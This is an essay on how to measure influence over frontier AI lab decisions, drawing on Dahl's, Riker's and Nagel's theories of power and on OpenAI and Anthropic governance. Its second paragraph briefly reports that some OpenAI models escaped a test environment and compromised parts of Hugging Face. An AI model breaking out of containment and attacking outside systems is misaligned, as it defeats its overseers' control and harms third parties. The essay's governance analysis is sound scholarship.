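# How to measure which actors influence frontier AI development decisions

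## What counts as influence over a frontier AI decision?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their decisions about what to train, release and permit affect many people, and quite a few of them try to influence those decisions. Employees resign in protest, investors attach conditions to their money, and governments pass laws. Only some of these efforts change what the labs do, and it is hard to tell which. Political scientists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1950s, often by asking who runs a city or who gets their way in a legislature.

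The disputes intensified in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026) reports that by November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether their companies should keep future models internal, and that some wanted training to stop.

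### The decisions

Most of the arguments concern one of five kinds of decision. The earliest is whether to start or halt a training run, the long computation that produces or improves a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this type stayed on hold. Another pause followed in September, and training restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

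After developing a model, a lab has to decide whether to release it, keep it internal, or release it with some abilities restricted. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of a "Model 2" that the company had no plans to offer to anyone else (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Internal use is a separate decision from public release. Under the procedure OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to staff use and another to reach the public.

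Terms of use set out what customers may do with a model. The best-known dispute over such terms came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

Labs also divide limited computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The company's total computing is much larger than the monitored portion.

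The last kind is a change to a published safety commitment. OpenAI's commitment is its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability. In the same announcement, the company promised to revise the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

### The actors and their levers

An actor is any person, group, office, company or government that could affect a decision. Eight sorts matter here.

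| Actor | Main lever |
|---|---|
| Executives | They run the company and make most of the decisions themselves |
| Directors | They appoint and dismiss the chief executive |
| Staff | They can withhold scarce skills, or go public |
| Investors | They attach conditions to money, and vote if their shares carry votes |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | They provide the computing power, or don't |
| Governments and courts | They make and enforce binding rules |
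| Customers | They can spend their money elsewhere |
| Outside critics | They can damage a lab's reputation and bring in lawmakers |

Some of these levers exist in legal documents. According to a guide to the two companies' governance by the blogger jeanne-s (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can hire and fire the directors of the business, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release that the company considers safe. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated for those powers when OpenAI restructured. Investors also had leverage in the restructuring. SoftBank offered OpenAI $30 billion but threatened to reduce the sum to $20 billion unless the company removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI removed the cap, though other investors may also have wanted it gone.

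Anthropic separates money from votes to an unusual degree. The company's October 2026 share filing shows that its seven founders hold a single joint share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board. Strategic partners mostly hold shares with no vote, and employees vote on a narrow set of issues. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which suggests that a supplier with no votes may still have considerable influence.

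Actors can also have influence because of what they might do. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and any of them could reduce its spending. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned publicly that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Fortune (2026). When news of the employees' worries came out in November, Congressman Greg Casar urged his party to prioritize oversight of the labs, according to International Business Times UK (2026).

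Governments can influence labs through law and through softer means. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to fit California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's AI Act, both of which bind the company. The federal review that both labs go through before a release, however, is voluntary.

### Resources, participation, prevailing and causing

A list of levers shows what each actor could try, but the usual mistake is to treat it as evidence of who changed anything. A hypothetical case shows the gaps between having a lever and changing a decision.

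Suppose a lab called Larkspur has finished a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The chief executive can release it in full on June 1, or release it with the hacking abilities locked for three months. She leans towards the full release. The firm that rents Larkspur its servers also prefers the full release, since more use means more rent. It could cripple the lab by cutting off its servers, but it stays out of the decision. An investor with a seat on the board argues for the full release at two meetings. A campaign group publishes an open letter demanding the lock, but the chief executive never reads it. In the last week of May, an engineer who also wants the full release runs a routine test and finds that the safeguards fail. He reports it, and the chief executive orders the lock.

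| Actor | Large resources | Took part | Got the outcome it wanted | Caused the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server firm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Investor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Campaign group | No | Yes, from outside | Yes | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A reporter who compared everyone's demands with the result would credit the campaign group and probably leave out the engineer. The chief executive fits the table badly, because she wanted one thing in mid-May and ordered another at the end of the month. Real decision-makers often change their minds like this. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, list changing preferences among the limits of any method that compares what actors wanted with what they got.

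Political scientists use "base of power" to mean the resources an actor could use to influence others, such as money, votes, chips, skills, or legal authority. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) describes this base as inert until someone exploits it. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), argues that a strong state can fail to get its way because its resources don't suit the situation. He adds that an asset in one setting can do harm in another. For example, a candidate who threatened voters with nuclear attack would lose a mayoral election. Research on lobbying partly supports his caution. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reports that Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues over four years and found no consistent relationship between lobbying money and success. The article also cites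 a major study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that reached a different conclusion, so the question remains open.

Participation is easier to observe than influence, so researchers often measure it instead. Dür and De Bièvre complain that some colleagues explain which groups get access to officials but not what that access achieves. William Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, warns that people in leadership positions sometimes have formal authority but no real power. Actors who participate little may also have influence. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) surveyed interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The leaders were judging their own success, which weakens the finding, but it fits a familiar suspicion that officials look after some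 interests without being asked.

An actor prevails in a disagreement when it gets the outcome it wanted, whatever the cause. Dahl's definition of power compares what happened with what would have happened if the actor had not acted, or had wanted something else. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right, which accomplishes nothing because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn off its usual course has power over it if the drivers turn because of his order.

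Studies of lobbying face the same difficulty. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a review of published success rates, treats a group's success as the sum of a baseline, which it would have had without lobbying, and the part its lobbying adds. A group that gets its way seven times in ten has achieved little if it would have done so six times in ten without lobbying. Observers can just as easily underestimate influence. Dür and De Bièvre note that this is likely when opponents lobby equally hard, because the group's effort then only makes its defeat less severe.

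The person who announces a decision may not be the one who caused it. In another of Dahl's examples, the president of a corporation issues policies and his top officials comply at once, but an investigation shows that every policy came to him first from the head of the sales department. Likewise, a reader can't conclude from a lab's announcements that its chief executive runs everything, though that may well be true.

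### Power over what?

The question "Who has the most power over AI?" has no answer until somebody names the scope, the set of decisions over which the influence is supposed to hold. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, borrows the reason from the political scientist Jack Nagel. If having power means causing something, then "X has power" is as incomplete as "X causes".

Even when the wording is precise, influence over different kinds of decisions can be hard to compare. Dahl noted that he could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and that the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it was impossible to say who had more power, because politics has no common unit, like money in a market, for comparing examinations with parking. Baldwin recalls in *The Faces of Power Revisited*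 that when Dahl later studied New Haven, he looked separately at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and the most influential people differed from one to the next.

Frontier labs show the same pattern. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest partner. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, but it had no authority over whether to train them, so it gave Microsoft a formal say only over release. At Anthropic, the founders hold a majority in most shareholder votes, but the Trust has the right to choose most of the directors. A chip supplier could presumably delay a training run by months, but it probably could not rewrite a clause on surveillance.

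A complete statement of influence also names the company, because an actor may have influence at one lab and none at another. The range of decisions it should cover is a matter of judgement. A single release is only one observation, from which we can infer almost nothing about the next. "Everything OpenAI decided in 2026" provides many observations but combines decisions as unrelated as model testing and parking. A scope like "whether OpenAI releases a model whose safety tests are in dispute" is probably about right, if there are enough cases.

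Ranking actors by influence has practical uses. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. It concludes that supplying information and lobbying are not enough to change how AI develops, and that finding and using the key influences on the most powerful players is perhaps the most crucial step. This conclusion rests on what facilitators saw in a game, so it is better as a reason to rank actors than as evidence about labs. Dür and De Bièvre give more general reasons for measuring influence: to judge whether a system is fair, to explain its results, and to advise on which proposals stand a chance.

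These purposes require different measurements. Someone asking whether frontier labs serve their investors better than the public mostly needs to know whose interests prevail, and it matters less whether the investors did anything to bring that about. A legislator considering legal protection for a lab's safety committee, or an engineer deciding whether to stay and argue or resign in public, needs to know whether such a committee has ever changed a release that would otherwise have gone ahead.

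## Can power be defined by what an actor gets done?

The simplest way to judge whether a lab's safety committee has power is to look at how often it gets its way. Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power in roughly this way in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance. The source of the power didn't matter to him, and he thought almost any personal quality or circumstance could put someone in a position to impose their will. That made the concept very broad, so he also defined a narrower one, authority, as the probability that a group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power, but it has authority only if it can also give those banks orders and expect them to obey. Suppliers and large customers of frontier labs are in a similar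 position to the bank, because they may be able to dictate terms to the labs but can't give them orders.

Under Weber's definition, an actor can count as powerful without causing the outcome it wants. A director who always happens to agree with the majority of her board would qualify, because she gets her way at every meeting despite the resistance of a minority.

### Dahl's measure

Dahl's definition excludes her because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. He measured the difference as a change in probability. In his example, a student called Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so asking gives Dahl no power over Jones. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred.

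Call the probability of the response p₁ if the actor acts and p₂ if it does not. The amount of power, which Dahl labelled M after the German word *Macht*, is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

For the threat to Jones, M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl's other example is a president who wants the Senate to raise taxes. The probability of a tax increase is 0.4 if the president appeals to the nation on television and 0.1 if he doesn't, so M = 0.3. His appeal quadruples the chance of success, but he would still lose six times in ten, so a tally of wins and losses would make him look weak.

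According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political philosopher Brian Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase that comes from trying "decisiveness". The president's 0.4 is made up of 0.1 luck and 0.3 decisiveness.

M ranges from 1, when the actor always brings about something that would never happen otherwise, to −1. When M is zero, the act makes no difference. When it is below zero, the actor has what Dahl called negative power. His example is a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, noticed that a father who expects this can keep his son at home by telling him to go swimming. A critic whose open letters make a lab's executives more resistant to the changes they call for would also have a negative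 M, and would do better not to publish them.

Dahl set three conditions for saying that one actor has power over another. First, the act must come before the response. Checking the order can show an investigator that a company president is only repeating what the head of sales told him. Second, there must be some connection between the two actors. Dahl left "connection" undefined and used this condition mainly to save work, since the researcher can stop looking where the actors had no opportunity for contact. The campaign group in the Larkspur example fails this condition because the chief executive never read its letter. Third, the act must change the probability of the response, so M can't be zero.

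A record of past decisions can appear to meet all three conditions even when the actor had no effect. Suppose presidents make television appeals only for tax bills that are already popular, and that popular bills pass 40% of the time and unpopular ones 10%, with or without an appeal. The record shows the same 0.4 and 0.1 as before, and a careless researcher would calculate an M of 0.3 for speeches that achieve nothing. Dahl avoided this problem in the case of Jones by assuming that nothing else relevant in the student's life had changed. Researchers who study real decisions can't assume that, so they need a reason to think that the cases with and without the act were otherwise alike. This is hard to establish for a frontier lab, which rarely makes the same decision twice.

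### Which actors can M rank?

When two actors seek the same response from the same people, ranking them is easy in principle. Dahl supposed that there is a 0.6 chance that at least two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support federal aid to education. Nothing he could do would change that chance, so his M, the change in probability he can produce, is zero. If Lyndon Johnson, then the majority leader, fully supported the aid, the chance might rise to 0.8, which would make his M 0.2. Johnson therefore has more power than Dahl over these senators on this question.

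Power is harder to compare when actors influence different people or different decisions. Someone who can sway 49 undergraduates on federal aid to education doesn't have the same power as someone who can sway 49 senators, even if the probabilities are identical. Dahl looked for a general property that would make two cases comparable and concluded that there isn't one, so researchers have to decide which cases are comparable based on what they want to find out. He did not think this made the choice arbitrary, since some comparisons are much more useful than others.

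Dahl also described a study that failed to separate issues. Researchers in a large Southern city asked local leaders whom they would choose to decide on "a project" before the community, and concluded that a small group at the top made the key decisions. But they hadn't asked separately about taxes, schools and attracting new industry, so the answers couldn't show whether the same few people led on every issue or different people led on each. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators, they treated foreign policy separately from taxes and the economy.

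The means must be comparable too. Dahl's own M over Jones is 0 if he asks and 0.98 if he threatens, so "Dahl's power over Jones" has no single value unless the act is specified. Suppose a researcher finds that an engineer's memo changed the chance of a delayed release by 0.1 and an investor's threat to withdraw its money changed it by 0.4. The investor may be more powerful, or the gap may exist only because the engineer wrote a memo instead of threatening to resign.

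### Power over people and power over outcomes

Johnson's power in Dahl's example is power over other senators. A voter alone in a booth has no power over anybody, but may still affect who wins. Riker thought political scientists had confused power over people with the ability to affect outcomes. He compared five formal definitions of power from the previous decade or so and found that they had surprisingly little in common.

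Some definitions concerned power over people. The sociologist Georg Karlsson measured an actor's power over someone by the gap between the best and worst results the actor could give them. Riker considered Dahl's definition close to this kind, because it concerns getting others to do one's bidding. Other definitions concerned power over outcomes. The political scientist James March held that an actor has more influence the more its choices narrow the possible outcomes. Riker pointed out that one kind of power can even rise as the other falls. Someone able to punish the other members of a group may cause them to form a coalition against him, and so lose control of the outcome.

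*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) gives the purest definition of power over outcomes. It proposes a way to calculate in advance how the rules of a legislature or committee divide power among its members. In the calculation, members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the member whose votes turn the supporters into a winning group is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal. With n members there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the members' indices always add up to 1.

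Riker's example has three actors who have equal chances of affecting the outcome and cannot influence each other. They could be a committee in which each member has one vote and two votes win. The members can join a coalition in 3! = 6 orders. The second to join is always pivotal, and each member is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/6, or one third. On Dahl's definition, no member has any power, because nothing one member does changes what another does. Riker lists the six possible power relations between them, and all are zero.

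Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of what a cause is. In everyday life, a cause is a recipe for getting a result. We say that heat makes iron glow because we can make iron glow by heating it. Scientists who want a full explanation look for the whole set of conditions that were necessary and sufficient for the result. If power means having a recipe for managing other people, nobody may have any, but if it is about the full explanation of outcomes, somebody always has some, because something always happens. Riker admitted that his first impulse was to abolish the concept of power, but he didn't expect his colleagues to agree, so he recommended revising it to be about outcomes.

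The gap between zero and one third depends partly on whom we treat as the respondent. In Dahl's tax example, the respondent is the whole Senate. If we likewise treat Riker's whole committee as the respondent and assume that the other two members vote at random, a proposal passes with probability 3/4 when a given member votes for it and 1/4 when that member votes against it. The difference is 1/2 for each of the three members. So a measure like Dahl's can be used for power over outcomes as well as over people.

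One remaining difference is that Shapley and Shubik's shares must add up to 1. Suppose competition among labs is so intense that a company would release its next model no matter who sat on its board. Every director's M would be close to zero, which seems right, but the index would still divide all the power among them. People who have left frontier labs sometimes say that commercial pressure leaves no one there much choice. Testing that claim requires a measure that can be zero for everyone at once.

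### Votes of 50, 49 and 1

Riker also sketched his own definition, in which an actor has more power the more outcomes its actions were necessary to bring about. He tried this on a committee in which A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. A proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes. A can win with either B or C, but B and C have only 50 votes between them and can't win without A.

The table lists the six orders. The third column gives Riker's count, in which everyone who has joined by the time the group reaches a majority counts as necessary. The last column lists only the members without whom that group would have lost.

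| Order of joining | Pivotal member | Counted by Riker | Strictly necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, B | C | A, C | A, C |
| B, A, C | A | A, B | A, B |
| B, C, A | A | A, B, C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A, C | A, C |
| C, B, A | A | A, B, C | A |

A is pivotal in four orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley-Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Riker counts A six times and B and C four times each, for a total of 14, so their shares are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

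His count contains a small error. In the two orders where A joins last, he includes both B and C, but the group would still have won if B alone or C alone had left, so neither was strictly necessary. Removing B and C from those two orders gives totals of 6, 2 and 2, and shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

We can also get the corrected shares another way. An actor is decisive if a change in its position alone would change the outcome. If the other two members vote at random, there are four equally likely combinations of their votes. A is decisive in three of them, all except the one where B and C both oppose the proposal. B is decisive only when A votes for the proposal and C votes against it. This gives 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B and, by the same reasoning, 1/4 for C, a measure called the Banzhaf index. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The unscaled values are also differences in probability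 of Dahl's kind. For example, a proposal passes half the time when B votes for it and a quarter of the time when B votes against it, a difference of 1/4.

*Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004) analyzes a committee with the same winning combinations and adds an index that counts only winning groups that need every member to win. There are two such groups, A with B and A with C, so A's share is 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each.

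| Method | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Strict necessity, or scaled Banzhaf | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Groups with no member to spare | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Riker's original count | 43% | 29% | 29% |

All four methods rank A first and give B and C equal power, although B has 49 times as many votes as C. The size of A's lead varies a good deal between methods, so a ranking from such an index is safer to quote than the percentages, even when everybody agrees on the rules and the votes.

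Anthropic's founders jointly hold a majority of the votes on most matters. When a simple majority decides one of those matters, their combined share is pivotal in every possible order of voting, so its power index is 1 and every other shareholder's is 0. The index doesn't show how the seven founders agree on a single vote, and it leaves out suppliers and governments, which have no votes.

### From acts to preferences

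Dahl's definition is hard to apply outside voting bodies because it requires an act. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, argued that Dahl's insistence on an act and a demonstrable connection excludes influence through manipulated information. It also excludes anticipated reactions, in which a decision-maker adjusts to an expected response before anyone has made a demand.

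In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel defined power by preferences instead of acts. On his definition, an actor has power over an outcome if the actor's preference about the outcome causes it. Dahl, who had taught Nagel, adopted the change a year later in the third edition of his textbook, *Modern Political Analysis*. According to Baldwin, Dahl did so because the new definition made it easier to take account of anticipated reactions. Baldwin considers this the only fundamental revision Dahl made to the concept in six editions. The textbook's vocabulary can confuse readers who know the 1957 article. Stinebrickner, who co-wrote the sixth edition, explains that the textbook uses "influence" for what political scientists often call power, and "power" for just one of seven forms of influence.

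Suppose Larkspur's chief executive is anxious not to annoy the firm that rents servers to the company, and can guess what it wants. The chance of a full release is 0.9 if the firm favours one and 0.3 if it would rather she held back. The firm never says anything, so there is no act whose effect we could measure. But we can still subtract the second probability from the first, as Dahl did. The difference is 0.6, which is a lot of influence.

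The two measures also give different results for the engineer at Larkspur. His report of the failed safeguards greatly raised the chance of the lock, so on Dahl's original measure he had considerable power. On Nagel's definition he had none, because his preference made no difference. He would have run the same test and written the same report if he had wanted the lock instead of the full release. Both results seem correct to me, but they answer different questions. Dahl's measure is the one to use for finding out whether safety tests change releases, and Nagel's is better for finding out whose wishes the lab follows.

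Preferences are harder to observe than acts. Actors hide what they want, or change it to suit what they expect to get. Braham mentions a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but is entirely powerless. A researcher who only checked whether wishes matched outcomes would rank him as equal in power to his master. Nagel's definition correctly classes him as powerless because his wishes don't cause anything, but the researcher needs other evidence to establish that they don't.

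### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Peter Morriss objected to defining power by its use. He argued that power is a capacity, which exists whether or not anyone uses it, and he called equating power with its use the exercise fallacy. Braham illustrates this with a grain of salt, which is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto with a two-thirds majority, even if the president never vetoes a bill. Braham thinks the fallacy leads to false statements about who has power and prevents us from judging how a set of rules distributes power separately from how people happen to behave under them.

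In a chapter written with Manfred Holler, he goes further and argues that a measure of an actor's power must leave out that actor's own preferences. In their example, Robinson Crusoe has a laptop and can use it either to read *Treasure Island* or to watch a Wagner opera. Crusoe can't stand Wagner and will never choose the opera, but he is still able to. If their argument is right, Nagel's definition is mistaken, and so are several newer measures of voting power.

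Napel and Widgrén take the other side in *Strategic Power Revisited*. They measure power by a player's marginal impact on the outcome, and object that the traditional indices ignore preferences and strategy. Braham reports how they treat a committee like the one with 50, 49 and 1 votes. Suppose A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to B or C. Whichever A approaches will accept almost nothing, because the alternative is nothing. Napel and Widgrén conclude that B and C are more or less powerless. Braham replies that B and C can refuse but don't want to.

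Braham's reply is convincing about what the word "power" means, but it is less helpful for predicting decisions. On Morriss's view, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the power to halt releases even if it never halts one. An outsider relying on the committee would also want to know whether its members would ever use that power.

It isn't obvious that Dahl committed the fallacy. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, recounts the charge that Dahl's definition identifies power only when somebody visibly exercises it. Baldwin answers that the critics were attacking one of Dahl's six measures of influence in New Haven, not his abstract concept. The formula supports Baldwin, because the chance that Jones would read the book if threatened is 0.99 even if Dahl never threatens him. The fallacy arises later, when a researcher estimates M from a record that contains only the threats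 people actually made.

Parietti objects instead that the definition is circular, because to say that A "can" get B to do something is already to say that A has the power to do so. The formula contains only probabilities, not the word "can". But it has to be applied to some act, and to find out how powerful an actor is, we need to know which acts the actor can perform, so the measurement still relies on "can".

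One definition that Riker reviewed suggests a way to combine the two views. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright defined an actor's power as the strength of the strongest act it could perform at the time. In Dahl's terms, that would be the largest M among the available acts. Dahl's power over Jones is then 0.98 even in a year when he only asks nicely, though this figure doesn't account for the downsides to him of carrying out the threat.

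The acts available to an actor depend on its circumstances. Dowding highlights Morriss's distinction between ability and "ableness". Roughly, ability is what an actor could do under suitable conditions, and ableness is what it can do under its actual conditions. A server firm has the ability to cripple a lab by cutting it off, but if its contract forbids that until next year, it lacks the ableness now. Morriss also warned against treating an actor's resources as its power. He called this the vehicle fallacy, the opposite error to the exercise fallacy.

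The main reply to Morriss is that we learn about capacities only by seeing them exercised. We know that an untouched grain of salt is soluble because other grains have dissolved. The same is true of powers granted by written rules. The US Constitution allows Congress to override a veto, but the text matters only because officials comply with it, and we know that they do from the times when Congress has used the power. Domhoff accepts that power is an underlying trait and compares it to magnetism, which we infer from its effects. He treats winning disputes as one of several signs of power, not all of which a powerful group will show on every occasion. He thinks that winning is the sign closest to the formal definition of power but the hardest to use accurately, because parts of a decision may stay hidden and participants misremember or exaggerate what they did.

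In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge doubts that social power is stable enough for us to infer what an actor can do from what it has done before. He considers whether the ability to use force, access to resources, or collective acceptance might ground such power, and argues that none of them gives an actor a capacity that holds across different social conditions. If he is right, a board's victory over its chief executive in one year may be poor evidence of who would win the next year, after the investors, staff and rules have changed. That is a reason to compare decisions made under similar conditions and to be wary of giving any actor a general score.

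We can also learn little about an actor's power from its record unless it has tried to use that power. A committee that used its strongest means to stop five releases, all of which went ahead, is probably weak. But if it has never tried to stop a release, we can infer almost nothing from its record about whether it could.

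## How are actors ranked by who prevails in disagreements?

In the 1950s the American sociologist Floyd Hunter concluded that a few business leaders dominated Atlanta, and another, C. Wright Mills, described a "power elite" that ran the whole country. In a 1958 article that Domhoff quotes, Dahl called it astounding that neither man had seriously examined "an array of specific cases". He also complained that theories of a ruling elite are hard to refute. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those don't rule either, that there are others behind them.

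Dahl proposed testing whether an elite rules by defining the group clearly, then collecting a fair sample of key decisions on which it wanted something different from any other group that might plausibly be in charge. If the elite does rule, it should regularly get its way in those decisions.

We could use this method to test the common claim that investors really control the frontier labs. We would have to name the investors before looking at any decisions, because otherwise we could keep adding whoever won. Then we would look for important decisions on which the investors disagreed with the executives, the staff or a safety committee. Decisions on which everybody agreed wouldn't help, since the investors would have got what they wanted no matter who was in charge.

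Domhoff thinks Dahl turned an argument about who rules into an argument about method. He seems partly right, because investors who helped choose a chief executive might seldom need to disagree with her, and the test gives no result for a group that never disagrees with anyone.

### New Haven

Dahl applied his approach in *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of party nominations, public schools and urban redevelopment in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. He and his assistants interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in the decisions. Dahl counted people as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed proposals, and found that only a small number had much of it.

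Dahl was particularly interested in whether business ran New Haven. According to Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Dahl listed 238 "Economic Notables", such as bank directors and the heads of companies with valuable property, and checked how often they appeared in each area he studied. They had no role in any of the eight school decisions, which ranged from an eye-testing programme to new procedures for promoting teachers. Party leaders chose the candidates for mayor without them. Business leaders and members of high society appeared in redevelopment 27 times as often as chance would predict, but they made up only a tenth of the participants. Dahl judged that the committee on which many of them sat merely approved what the mayor wanted.

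Dahl rejected the idea that the notables secretly ran New Haven. He pointed out that none of his fifty interviewees had even hinted at a secret group, although researchers in other cities had easily uncovered supposedly hidden elites. He also found that the pattern of leadership changed quickly. Before 1953, each area had its own leaders, who mostly did not interfere with one another. A few years later, the new mayor, Richard Lee, was at the centre of a coalition that covered several areas. A ranking of the city's leaders from 1950 would have been badly out of date by 1957, and rankings of people at a frontier lab probably go out of date faster.

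Domhoff later restudied the city, using archives and the transcripts of Dahl's interviews. He objects that Dahl chose the three areas arbitrarily. Most of the notables lived in the suburbs, and many of the rest sent their children to private schools, so they had little reason to care about eye tests. They did care about what the schools cost, and they had plenty of control over that because business people held most seats on the board that prepared the city's budget.

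This objection is damaging by Dahl's own 1958 standard. There is no evidence that the notables disagreed with school officials about the eight decisions, so the officials' success doesn't show who would have won a disagreement. Dahl showed that business leaders didn't run the schools, but they might still have got their way if they had wanted something.

The dispute over redevelopment is harder to settle. Dahl gave most of the credit to Mayor Lee, who took office in 1954, when the programme was at a standstill. Domhoff replies that the business community and Yale University were the earliest and strongest backers of redevelopment. He says the programme moved forward because Congress changed the federal law in 1954, the state's highest court ruled on whether redevelopment was constitutional, and the state agreed to pay for a highway. Domhoff has spent his career arguing that business dominates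 American politics, and he writes about Dahl's work with some scorn. Still, he has identified a real weakness in counting successful proposals, because a mayor who takes office just as money becomes available will look like a gifted initiator even if he isn't one.

Counting successful proposals and vetoes is harder than it looks. According to *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, Dahl never explains what he means by a veto. The article also mentions Sidney Silverman, a British member of parliament who introduced a bill to abolish hanging. The bill was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to make sure it passed. A tally of successful proposals would credit Silverman, even though he couldn't have passed the bill on his own.

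### Ranking 34 senators

A legislature that records its votes allows a more mechanical approach. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir ranked the 34 US senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. Dahl explains the reasoning in his 1957 article. Suppose the Senate passes a bill with probability p₁ if a senator works for it, p₂ if he works against it, and p₃ if he does nothing. His support raises the chance by p₁ − p₃, and his opposition lowers it by p₃ − p₂. Added together, these give his total influence:

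(p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The result has the same form as M, except that it compares support with opposition instead of action with inaction. Because p₃ cancels out, the researchers didn't need to know what happened when a senator did nothing. They couldn't have found out, because nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before each vote. They used each senator's recorded vote as a sign of the position he had taken beforehand, although this overstates the influence of a senator who waits to see which side will win and then joins it.

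They then compared the senators two at a time. Dahl uses Walter George and William Knowland as an example, but the following probabilities are invented. Each is the share of bills that pass, given the positions of both men.

| | George in favour | George opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowland in favour | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Knowland opposed | 0.7 | 0.2 |

George's support raises the chance of passage by 0.5, whether Knowland is in favour (from 0.4 to 0.9) or opposed (from 0.2 to 0.7). Knowland's support raises it by only 0.2, whichever side George is on. A senator had to have the larger effect in both cases to rank higher, so George ranks above Knowland.

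In ordinary cases, a shortcut is to rank two senators by whose side does better when they disagree, because the bills on which they agree cancel out of the comparison. Here, bills pass 70% of the time when, of the two, only George supports them, and 40% of the time when only Knowland does, so George ranks higher.

The shortcut fails when a senator's support makes a bill less likely to pass. The researchers ignored the sign of each difference, so a senator whose support reliably led bills to fail would have ranked as highly influential. Dahl mentions that at least one senator seemed to have this effect on some kinds of issues.

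With 34 senators there are 34 × 33 / 2 = 561 possible pairs. The researchers tabulated only 158 (28%) for foreign policy and 206 (37%) for taxes and the economy. For many pairs, the two senators' relative positions must therefore depend on how each compared with other senators.

The two rankings had little in common. Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the top third of both, while about four senators would be expected there if the rankings were unrelated. Warren Magnuson tied for first place on foreign policy but was in the bottom third on taxes. Six senators, including Harry Byrd and Eugene Millikin, were in the top third on taxes and the bottom third on foreign policy. Averaging the two scores would have placed these men in the middle, which would be wrong for both subjects.

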